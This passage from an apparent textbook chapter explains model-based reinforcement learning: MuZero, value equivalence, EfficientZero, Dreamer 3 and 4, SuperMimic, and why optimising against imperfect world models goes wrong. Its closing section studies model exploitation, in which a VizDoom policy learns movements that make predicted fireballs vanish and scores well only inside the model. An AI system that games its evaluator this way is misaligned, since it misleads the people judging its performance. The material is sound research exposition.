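Suppose the search has completed nine simulations. Three went through the top-right corner, averaging a value of 0.9, and four went through middle right, averaging 0.5. Two of the bottom squares had one each, with poor results. The top-right corner scores $0.9 + 1.25 \times 0.3 \times 3/4$, or about 1.18. Middle right scores 0.80 and the untried bottom square about 0.38, so the tenth simulation begins in the top-right corner.

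The simulation keeps choosing actions by the same formula until it reaches one that has not yet been tried from the current hidden state. It then runs the dynamics network once to get the next hidden state and the prediction network once to evaluate that state. Finally, it adds the new state to the tree and updates the averages along the path.

MuZero's search has no rule for ending a game, so it keeps predicting moves after the winning move, when the real game would be over. This does no harm, because the network has learned in training to predict the same value for every step after the end. The search also has no list of free squares beyond the first move, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never happen in real games.

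Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. During training, MuZero chooses each move with probability proportional to the number of simulations that began with it. If 720 of the 800 began with the top-right corner, MuZero would play there with probability 0.9. The real game program then receives the move and returns the new board and the result.

### What the training compares

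MuZero stores its games and trains on short stretches of them. It encodes one stored position, then runs the dynamics network forward for five steps, using the moves that were actually played but without looking at the later boards. At each step it compares its predictions with the record, and training reduces the total error:

$$\text{total error} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,E_{\text{reward}}(r^k, u^k) + E_{\text{value}}(v^k, z^k) + E_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}^k, \pi^k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

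The first term compares the predicted reward $r$ with the real reward $u$. The second compares the predicted value $v$ with $z$, which in board games is the final result. In Atari, $z$ is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the discounted reward after that. The third compares the network's action probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with $\pi$, the proportion of times the search tried each action. The last term is the same as in AlphaZero. Its $c$ is a different constant from the one in the search.

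MuZero's training loss has no term that compares the hidden state with the next board or screen. Training therefore doesn't push the network to keep details that are irrelevant to rewards, values or good moves.

### Value equivalence

Many earlier world models tried to predict the whole of the next screen, which uses up much of a network's capacity on scenery. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of when a model can leave things out. They start from the calculation that a planner performs when it looks one step ahead:

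$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

The action $A$ comes from the policy $\pi$, $S'$ is the next state, and $v$ is an estimate of how good each state is. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of such estimates if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and estimate in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and estimates will get the same results from either model.

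In the maze from section 1, two squares that are both ten steps from the goal have the same value under the best policy. If a move leads to one of them and the model predicts the other, the one-step calculation is still correct. But if the goal moves, the two squares may no longer be equally far from it, and then the model will give wrong values.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as more policies and value estimates are added, until only the true model is left. A full description of where each move leads in the 47-square maze has 8,648 free numbers. By their bound, a model that must be right for all four moves and ten independent value estimates has at most 6,956 free numbers, and one that must be right for 47 independent estimates has none.

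Grimm and colleagues also compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state. They limited the capacity of both kinds and trained them on data gathered with random actions. In small tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole, planning with the value-equivalent models generally produced better policies, especially when capacity was most limited. The theory fits MuZero only loosely, as the researchers acknowledge, but it explains why a model that can't reproduce the next screen may still be good enough for choosing a move.

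### The simulator still supplies the data

MuZero can search without the rules, but it learns its model by playing in a program that applies them exactly. It trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or about five billion environment steps, since the agent holds each action for four frames. A person playing at normal speed would need more than ten years without a break to see that many frames. MuZero's training took 12 hours, which is about 7,700 times normal speed.

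Schrittwieser and colleagues don't say how many games or moves MuZero played in total for the board games. Training drew about two billion starting positions from the latest million games, while 1,000 TPUs generated new games. MuZero kept most of AlphaZero's settings and reached a similar strength, so a reasonable guess is that it also played tens of millions of games of each board game.

A learned model also doesn't make the first reward easier to find. MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge in the standard test, even after training on 20 billion frames.

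In 2022 DeepMind put MuZero to its first practical use, choosing compression settings for YouTube videos, and reduced the amount of data needed by about 4% on average. This environment was also convenient, because a video encoder is a program that engineers can run as often as they like, and they can measure the result exactly.

### From ten years of play to two hours

The record of a past game stays accurate, but the search results stored with it go out of date as the network improves. A variant called MuZero Reanalyse searches stored positions again with the latest network, which gives better training targets without any new environment steps. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of the original amount, the 2019 version still had a median score of 731%.

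*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) took this further by varying the share of training targets that came from old data while keeping total computation the same. Its results appear below with those of EfficientZero, a MuZero variant designed to learn from very little data.

| Agent | Frames per game | Environment steps | Play at normal speed | Median score | Games |
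|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 5 billion | 10.6 years | 2,041% | 57 |
| MuZero Reanalyse (2021) | 200 million | 50 million | 39 days | 1,006% | 57 |
| MuZero Reanalyse (2021) | 20 million | 5 million | 4 days | 127% | 57 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 400,000 | 100,000 | 2 hours | 109% | 26 |
| MuZero with EfficientZero's budget | 400,000 | 100,000 | 2 hours | 23% | 26 |

The scores for 26 games aren't directly comparable with those for 57, but the last two rows use the same games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traces MuZero's poor result on those games to three problems, and EfficientZero includes a remedy for each.

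When MuZero has few steps of experience to learn from, the most important problem is that rewards, values and search results carry too little information to train its model. EfficientZero therefore adds a loss term that trains the predicted hidden state to match the encoding of the screen that actually came next. Without this term, EfficientZero's median human-normalized score falls from 109% to 34%.

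The exact timing of a reward is also hard to predict. When a player in Pong fails to move towards the ball, it is easy to predict that they will lose the point, but hard to predict on which frame. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one. Its last change corrects value targets from old games, which were played by a weaker policy. It uses fewer of the recorded rewards for older games and estimates the remaining value with a new search.

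The added loss term departs from pure value equivalence because it trains the network to keep information about the next screen whether or not that information affects the score. Ye and colleagues trained a separate network to turn EfficientZero's predicted hidden states back into pictures. This network could recover the basic scene several steps ahead, but only if EfficientZero had been trained with the extra term. Letting the model ignore most of the scene, as MuZero does, seems to work well with billions of steps of play but badly with 100,000.

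EfficientZero used 50,000 times fewer frames than MuZero, but it didn't play as well. It beat the human baseline in 14 of the 26 games. On Seaquest it scored about 1,100 points, compared with 42,000 for the human player and nearly a million for MuZero. The humans had also practised for about two hours, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

EfficientZero V2 appears to be the strongest descendant of MuZero when environment steps are limited. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *EfficientZero V2* that it did better than DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns from its world model's predictions, on 50 of 66 tasks, using 50,000 to 200,000 environment steps. Its search samples a few actions at a time, so it can handle continuous controls, such as the force a motor applies, as well as a fixed set of buttons. This widened the range of tasks more than it reduced the data needed,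 since the Atari test still allows 100,000 steps.

This test, called Atari 100k, remains hard. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), whose method is not built on MuZero, reports an average of about 1,200 points on the game Alien. EfficientZero scored about 800, and the human baseline is about 7,100.

A budget of 100,000 steps matters outside games because a physical machine could complete it. A robot acting ten times a second would take under three hours, but it would take almost 16 years to complete MuZero's five billion steps. However, EfficientZero still relied on the Atari emulator for exact scores and effortless restarts, which a physical robot would not have.

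### Where the learned model is accurate

MuZero's model only has to be accurate in the situations its search considers. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurate it is in other situations. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for chosen sequences of actions with the total the real environment gave.

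The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost perfect a step or two ahead, but the errors grew steadily with the horizon, even within the five or ten steps the model had been trained to predict. He et al. then tried every possible short sequence of actions from each state, such as all 256 ways of pushing left or right eight times in the pole task. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward.

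The same weakness limits how much an agent can improve by planning. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training made large errors in evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search can't find a better policy if the model assigns it too low a value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test there covered only the next five steps.

He and his colleagues also ran the search without the network's action probabilities, so it initially treated all actions as equally promising. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the results depended only on the model. This worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. With the probabilities restored, planning improved on the network's own choices in the pole and landing tasks, but much less than planning with the true environment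 did.

The action probabilities therefore save time and also steer the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. This would also explain MuZero's results in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the learned model was as good as the exact rules even when the search ran for 10 seconds a move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. Those searches kept to moves that the network rated as probable, and the model had been trained on millions of self-play games full of such moves. In Atari, longer searches stopped helping after about 100 simulations.

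Work on learning from fixed records also suggests that deep search isn't always worth the computation. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced MuZero's tree search with a single predicted step and scored 43% higher on a large set of recorded Atari games. The one-step version reached one benchmark score in an hour, while the version with tree search took almost 18 hours.

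He et al. did not test new tasks, but their results suggest that a MuZero model trained once would be hard to reuse. Suppose an agent that has mastered Breakout must now leave one particular brick standing. The physics of the ball is the same, but the model has learned to predict the old rewards, and its hidden state may not record precisely enough which brick is which. The new goal also requires sequences of actions that the old policy rarely took, and the model is least accurate on those. The agent would have to collect more data from the real game, though perhaps less than it needed the first time.

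The study covers only the original MuZero in three environments without chance events, so it doesn't show that every learned model has this weakness to the same degree. He and colleagues suggest that models trained to reconstruct the agent's observations, or to keep their hidden states consistent as EfficientZero does, might generalise better from little data.

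## How does Dreamer learn from predicted experience?

Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and his collaborators began in 2019, trains its policy on rollouts generated by its world model, a method called imagination training. In the real task, the agent follows this policy, whereas MuZero uses its world model to compare possible moves before making one. Imagination training can turn a few environment steps into a large amount of experience, and the latest version of Dreamer takes no environment steps during training.

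### Sixteen steps at a time

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, Dreamer 3. Its world model keeps a memory $h$, a block of numbers that it updates at every step, and a compressed code $z$ for what the agent currently observes:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The equation on the left updates the memory using the previous code and the action $a$. The equation on the right draws a guess at the next code before the agent makes a new observation. Other small networks use the memory and the code to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. As the world model trains on stored experience, an encoder supplies the true code for each observation, and the guess is adjusted to be closer to it. Because the guess is a random draw, the model can represent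 several possible outcomes of one action, which the original MuZero's model can't.

An imagined rollout starts from a stored observation. The encoder turns it into a code, the policy picks an action, and the model predicts the next code and the reward. The policy then picks an action for the predicted code, and so on for 16 steps. The rollouts take little compute because the model doesn't need to generate images.

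Sixteen steps last less than a second in Minecraft, and most rewards lie further off. Another network, the critic, therefore estimates the return from each state onwards. Dreamer combines the critic's estimates $v$ with the predicted rewards $r$ by working backwards from the end of the rollout:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\right], \qquad R_{\text{end}} = v_{\text{end}}$$

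The discount $\gamma$ is 0.997. The number $\lambda$, here 0.95, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets compared with the critic's estimate at the next state. If the model predicts that the episode will end, the terms after that point drop out.

Suppose the agent is standing in front of a tree and the critic values every state at 2. (The numbers are invented, and the rollout has only three steps.) The model predicts rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the last for collecting a log. From the last step back to the first, the returns are 2.99, 2.94 and 2.88. The critic's estimate for the starting state was 0.88 too low, so training raises it and makes the three actions more likely. The agent still has to chop the tree in the actual game, and what it observes there becomes new training data for the world model.

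Training the policy does not change the world model. If it did, training could raise the predicted return by making the model's predictions more optimistic.

### Practice instead of search

MuZero runs many simulations before each move, while Dreamer runs its policy network once and samples an action. This moves computation from play to training, which suits a machine that has to act 20 times a second. The drawback is that Dreamer doesn't search ahead when it meets an unfamiliar situation, so it has to rely on what its policy has already learned.

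The two agents' models also keep different information, because Dreamer trains its codes to reconstruct the observation, including the scenery, and MuZero doesn't. When Hafner and colleagues blocked each kind of training signal from shaping the codes, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on rewards and values. That fits EfficientZero's result in the last section, where a loss term about the next screen made a large difference when data were scarce. Hafner and colleagues also report that Dreamer 3 outscored MuZero on the Atari test with 200 million frames per game, using a fraction of the computing.

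### Dreamer 3 and the diamond

The first Dreamer handled only continuous controls, such as motor forces, and the second beat the human baseline on Atari. The third became known for Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and craft tools in a world that is different every time. Researchers had long treated finding a diamond as a test of long-term learning. A player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron to make an iron pickaxe, and dig deep underground with it. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

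Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents from scratch, and each found at least one diamond within 100 million environment steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each agent trained for nine days on one GPU. None of the three other algorithms they tested found a diamond. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) called Dreamer the first algorithm, to their knowledge, to find a diamond without human data or a curriculum.

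The agent practiced far more in the model than in the game. Training replayed each stored step about 32 times. If every replayed step started a 16-step rollout, the agent took about 500 imagined steps for each real one, or about 80 years of imagined play in total.

However, the task was easier than the one people face. The agent received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, read its inventory as a list of numbers, and crafted items with a single action. Blocks were also made easier to break, because a policy that samples its actions would struggle to hold a key down long enough. Every agent found a diamond at least once over thousands of attempts, but at the end of training the agents found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

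### Dreamer 4: learning only from recordings

Dreamer 3 still had to play for 1,400 hours, much of it badly. A half-trained robot that practised for that long could damage itself or hurt someone. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore made the task harder for their next agent, Dreamer 4, which had to learn Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings and could not play the game until the final test.

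The recordings come from contractors whom OpenAI paid to play, and contain 2,541 hours of video with every mouse movement and key press. Dreamer 4 learns from these recordings in three phases.

World-model pretraining comes first. A network with 400 million parameters learns to compress each frame from about 690,000 colour values to 8,192 numbers. A 1.6-billion-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues trained these networks on 256 to 1,024 TPUs, whereas Dreamer 3 used a single GPU.

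In the next stage, agent finetuning, the same transformer learns to imitate the players. The researchers labelled stretches of the recordings with 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. Given a task, one small output network (a "head") learns to predict the player's next actions, which is called behavioural cloning, and another learns to predict the reward for completing the task. The part of the transformer that predicts frames has no access to the task, so its predictions can depend on the player's actions but not directly on the player's goal. Otherwise it might learn to predict diamonds whenever the task was to find one.

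Reinforcement learning happens only in the last phase, imagination training. Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings, and the transformer generates what follows. A value head, acting as the critic, learns to estimate returns. Only the value and policy heads change. The transformer stays frozen, so the imagined game keeps the same rules as the policy improves. Letting the whole transformer adapt brought small further gains but took more compute.

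### Four passes for each frame

Dreamer 4 generates each compressed frame from random noise. An ordinary diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators, removes the noise gradually, typically in 64 or more passes. With 64 passes, Hafner and colleagues' starting design produced 0.8 frames a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, while Minecraft runs at 20.

Cutting the number of passes to four raised the speed to 9.1 frames a second but made the video worse. Its Fréchet video distance, a measure of how much generated video differs from real video, rose from 306 to 875. Dreamer 4 solves this by telling the network how large a step to take from noise towards the finished frame, and training it so that one large step ends where two steps of half the size would. With this change, four passes gave a distance of 329, almost as good as with 64 passes. The full set of improvements reduced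 the distance to 57 and raised the speed to 21 frames a second. One of them was to have the network predict the clean frame instead of the direction towards it, which kept small errors from building up over long videos.

A single copy of this world model therefore runs no faster than Minecraft, even on a chip far more powerful than the game needs. Its advantage is that the agent can practise without access to the game.

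### A penalty for leaving the players behind

During imagination training, Dreamer 4 keeps a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after cloning, and it pays a penalty for moving away from that copy. In simplified notation, training reduces

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\ln \pi}_{\text{worse}} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\ln \pi}_{\text{better}} \;+\; 0.3\;\overline{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{cloned}}\right]$$

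Here $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to an action, and the bars are averages. The first two terms make actions less likely if they turned out worse than the value head estimated, and more likely if better. The size of the difference has no effect, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the cloned policy's.

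Suppose there are two possible actions, and training has raised the probability of one to 50%. If the cloned policy gave that action 30%, the penalty is about 0.03. If the cloned policy gave it 1%, the penalty is about 0.48, or 18 times as much. The penalty is therefore small when the policy comes to prefer the better of the actions people often took, but large when it shifts towards actions they rarely took, for which the world model has seen little data. Staying near the data is a common defence against model errors, and Section 6 discusses its drawbacks.

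### What Dreamer 4 achieved

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games of up to an hour, each in a new random world and with an empty inventory at the start. The table gives the percentage of games in which the agent obtained each item. VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that learned by cloning the play in 270,000 hours of web video, after another network estimated the players' actions. The next three columns show agents that cloned the contractors' play. One started from scratch, one from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one from Dreamer 4's world model.

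| Item | VPT | Cloning from scratch | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
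| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven of the thousand games, and the other agents never did. Seven successes are too few to give a precise rate, so the iron pickaxe is a better measure of what imagination training added. The last two columns show the same agent before and after that training. Its success rate for the iron pickaxe rose from 16.9% to 29.0%, and the average time to get one fell from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

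An even larger gain came before any imagined practice. Cloning from scratch produced an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games, while cloning that started from the world model produced one in 16.9%. Learning to predict the video had evidently taught the network much that was useful for playing.

People also supplied the plan, a fixed list that set the agent's next task throughout each test game, from mining ten logs to mining a diamond. Without task labels or the list, the agent cloned from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games. With a discount of 0.997 and 20 steps a second, the horizon is about 17 seconds, but reaching a diamond takes 20 minutes, which may be why the list mattered so much. VPT had no list either, so the fair comparison is with the unlabelled agent, which made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of games, while VPT never made one.

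Dreamer 4's performance is not superhuman. It found a diamond in only 0.7% of games, though when it did, it took 20.7 minutes on average, close to the pace of an experienced player. It also learned from people who already knew how to play. Its success rate isn't comparable with Dreamer 3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had only the screen image, used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, and had twice as long per game.

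Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer 4's world model directly by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, Oasis. They had to leave out Genie 3, DeepMind's more general video model, because its controls are too limited for Minecraft. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in its inventory screen sometimes blur or change into something else. The inventory errors may matter more than they seem to, because an agent needs an accurate inventory to practise crafting.

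Recordings that include the player's actions are scarcer than plain video. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model gained at least 85% as much accuracy as it did with all of them. Such a model for a robot might therefore be trained mostly on video without recorded actions. The diamond experiment didn't test this, since its agents had all the actions.

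### An hour on a real robot

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) had already trained the second version of Dreamer on four physical robots, without a simulator or demonstrations. A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over in 5 minutes, to stand after about 25, and to walk after an hour. In the same time, a standard model-free algorithm learned only to roll over. The researchers then began pushing the Dreamer-trained robot with a pole, and within 10 minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and to get back up after hard ones.

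At 20 actions a second, an hour is 72,000 environment steps, less than the budget of the Atari 100k test. The robot had help from a five-part reward, whose parts switched on one after another as it got upright, straightened its legs and moved forward, and from a person who carried it back whenever it ran out of room. The result comes from a single training run.

One of the robot arms learned from camera images to move balls between two bins, and reached 2.5 balls a minute within eight hours. It received rewards only for grasping a ball and for dropping it, and made little progress for the first two hours. Two model-free algorithms learned only to pick up a ball and drop it back in the same bin. Wu and colleagues describe the arm as approaching the speed of a person controlling it with a joystick, so this result isn't superhuman either. But it shows that imagination training can let a robot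 learn a simple skill with only a few hours of real practice.

### SuperMimic: a world model of a simulator

*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao et al., 2026) applies imagination training where engineers already have a good simulator. It trains a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to reproduce recorded human movements such as dancing, rolling and jumping. Three stages repeat throughout training. Thousands of simulated robots run the current policy in a conventional physics simulator, a world model learns to predict the simulator's results, and the policy then practises in the world model for 32 steps (0.64 seconds) at a time.

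A learned copy of a simulator has two advantages over the original. It runs more than ten times as fast at the batch sizes tested. It is also differentiable, so SuperMimic can use calculus to compute how a slight change in each motor command would alter later rewards. PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, estimates this by trying slightly different actions and comparing the results. When both methods trained inside the same kind of world model, SuperMimic matched PPO's best score with about a sixty-fourth of the imagined steps.

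A critic again estimates the rewards that would come after the rollout ends. Without one, training failed for rollouts of 16 steps or fewer. With 32-step rollouts, a policy trained without a critic could follow the motions about as well as one trained with a critic, but it kept stumbling after even a gentle push. Recovering from a push can take longer than the 0.64 seconds that 32 steps cover, so the benefit of regaining balance may come only after the rollout has ended.

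SuperMimic's main claim is that it needs over 1,000 times fewer GPU-hours than *SONIC* (2025), which trained its controller with model-free learning on 128 GPUs for seven days, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. SuperMimic passed the score of SONIC's released controller after three hours on one GPU, about 7,200 times fewer GPU-hours. The score measures how closely the simulated robot follows 129,514 recorded motions.

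That ratio compares hours of graphics-chip time, but SuperMimic's chip had a peak speed up to 5.5 times that of SONIC's. SuperMimic also trained on less motion data, 265 hours compared with SONIC's 611. Dividing the ratio by both differences still leaves a factor of nearly 600. The ratio also compares the time SuperMimic took to reach a target with SONIC's entire training run, and SONIC may have come close to its final score well before the seventh day.

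A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence. Liao and colleagues trained PPO directly in the simulator, with the same 40 motion clips, reward and network sizes as SuperMimic. SuperMimic reached a score of 0.82 in 1.2 hours on one GPU, while PPO reached only 0.72 after 18 hours on eight. SuperMimic therefore needs less GPU time, but this experiment can't show how much less, because PPO never reached the target.

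On the full set of motions, SuperMimic failed on 25 after three hours and on none after 9.8 hours with two GPUs, while SONIC's released controller failed on 179. Both systems had trained on these motions, so the counts don't measure how well either performs on new ones. *SONIC* includes a separate test on 7,016 clips of kinds of movement absent from its training data.

SuperMimic still needs a simulator. Its world model learned only from simulated data, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, and every round of training collected more of that data. If the simulator models friction incorrectly, a world model that copies it perfectly will too. The policy did work on the physical robot for the four motions they show, including a 360-degree flip, but the world model had no data from that robot. Training also covered only flat ground with no objects to handle, conditions that conventional simulators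 already reproduce well.

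## Why does optimising against an imperfect model find its errors?

A policy trained in a world model receives whatever reward the model predicts, so training reinforces behaviour that exploits the model's errors just as it reinforces real skill. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an unusually clear case of this model exploitation.

### Monsters that stopped firing

Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

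They first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame to 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The policy had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary algorithm tried many settings of them inside the world model and moved towards those that kept the agent alive longest. The policy played the real game only after this training.

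The world model had learned a good deal from the recordings, including where the walls were and how several fireballs fly at once, but it couldn't track how many monsters there were. In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that worked only in the model. In some rollouts, its movements kept the predicted monsters from firing at all. If a fireball did start to form, the policy could move in a way that made it disappear.

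Like Dreamer's, this world model draws each outcome at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it has learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely outcomes, and higher ones make unlikely outcomes more common. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each policy in 100 episodes of the real game.

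| Temperature | Steps survived in the world model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play survives about 210 steps, so the two policies with nearly perfect scores in the model were no better than random in the game. Anyone who chose among the five policies by their training scores would have picked the worst one.

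The results at temperature 0.10 are easier to explain than the vanishing fireballs. The monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it had no chance to learn to dodge. To make a fireball vanish, however, the policy had to discover particular movements. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest two reasons it could. First, the movements lead to situations unlike those in the recordings, where the model is often wrong. Second, the policy receives the model's internal memory as an input, as if a player could read the game engine's memory. This makes it easier to find actions that push the memory into a favourable state.

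A higher temperature made the tricks less reliable. At 1.15, the model's fireballs moved more erratically than those in the real game, and the policy did better in the game than in the model. But finding the best temperature required testing in the real game, because scores inside the model only fell as the temperature rose.

### Choosing the highest estimate

The evolutionary algorithm selected for high predicted scores, not for errors in the model, but an error that raises a score also makes that score more likely to be selected.

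*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate of an option's value is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option that looks best is worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate. With 100 such options the highest estimate averages about 2.5, and with a million it averages about 4.9. Similar policies share many of the same errors, so comparing a million policies produces a smaller overestimate than comparing a million independent guesses, but a longer search still has more chances to find an overestimate.

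Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the general rule for any set of uncertain estimates $X_a$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a X_a\right] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[X_a\right]$$

The left side is the average of the highest estimate, and the right side is the highest of the averages. In Murphy's example, an agent chooses between two moves. One ends the episode with a reward of 0. The other leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. The first move is better, but after a few tries some of the many actions will probably have given high rewards by luck, and Q-learning may then rate the second move higher.

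An inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains that the harm is greatest when the true difference between two actions is about as large as the error in the estimates. Suppose the estimates for two actions each have an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true difference is 0.1, the agent often picks the wrong action but loses only about 0.05 on average. If the difference is 1, the average loss is about 0.24. If the difference is 5, the agent almost never picks the wrong action, and the average loss is about 0.001.

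In a task with many steps, though, an error at one state can spread to others. If the model wrongly predicts that the monsters won't shoot in one corner of the room, every route to that corner looks better than it is, even routes that would otherwise look clearly bad.

Testing the model on data it has not seen doesn't solve the problem, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to help more of them find work, designed so that no assignment method could do better than chance. A standard method fitted a model to past assignments, used it to choose new ones, and then used a model to estimate the benefit. It produced an estimated employment gain of about 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in published studies.

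Bastani and colleagues explain that optimisation changes which assignments are made, so a model that is accurate on past assignments can still have large errors on the new ones. Checking the result with a second model, fitted to separate data, may not help, since the two models may both be wrong in the same direction. Each assignment is a one-off decision, so the false gain doesn't depend on errors building up over time. Bastani and colleagues' criticism doesn't show that the real programmes fail. After they shared it, the team behind one of the programmes produced new estimates that don't rely on a model, and these showed a benefit.

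Reinforcement learning from a fixed set of records has the same problem. A world model usually learns to predict the recorded outcomes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that this goal differs from the agent's goal of collecting reward. Value equivalence, the theory behind MuZero's model, is meant to bring the two goals closer together. A model can have a small average error over the records and still be very wrong about a situation that rarely occurs in them, and the policy may learn to seek that situation out.

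### Small errors over many steps

A world model usually predicts one step at a time, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can magnify small errors until the final prediction is useless.

How fast the errors grow depends on the system the model describes. Let $e$ be the largest error the model makes in a single step, and let $L$ be the most by which one step can multiply an error already present. After $k$ steps, the total error is at most

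$$e\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}\right) = e\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this growth rate in a slightly simpler form. Suppose the model adds up to 1 millimetre of error to an object's position at each step. If each step also enlarges existing errors by 10%, the total error is at most 3.6 centimetres after 16 steps and about 1.2 metres after 50. If each step shrinks them by 10%, the total never exceeds 1 centimetre. Errors grow when the model predicts a pole that is starting to topple, because a slight difference in its angle soon becomes a large one. They shrink when it predicts a pendulum that friction is bringing to rest.

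An error also changes what the model predicts next. Once the predicted scene differs from anything in the training data, the error per step may grow as well, so using the same $e$ for every step can be too optimistic.

Video models that generate practice for robots have this weakness too. *WoVR* (2026) describes models that generate each new frame from their own earlier frames, which amplifies early mistakes. The resulting video can look convincing even when the movement is physically impossible. It may also end with the robot completing its task when the same actions would have failed in reality, and the policy is then rewarded for them. Longer rollouts give such errors more time to build up and give the optimiser more errors to exploit.

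### The simulation lemma

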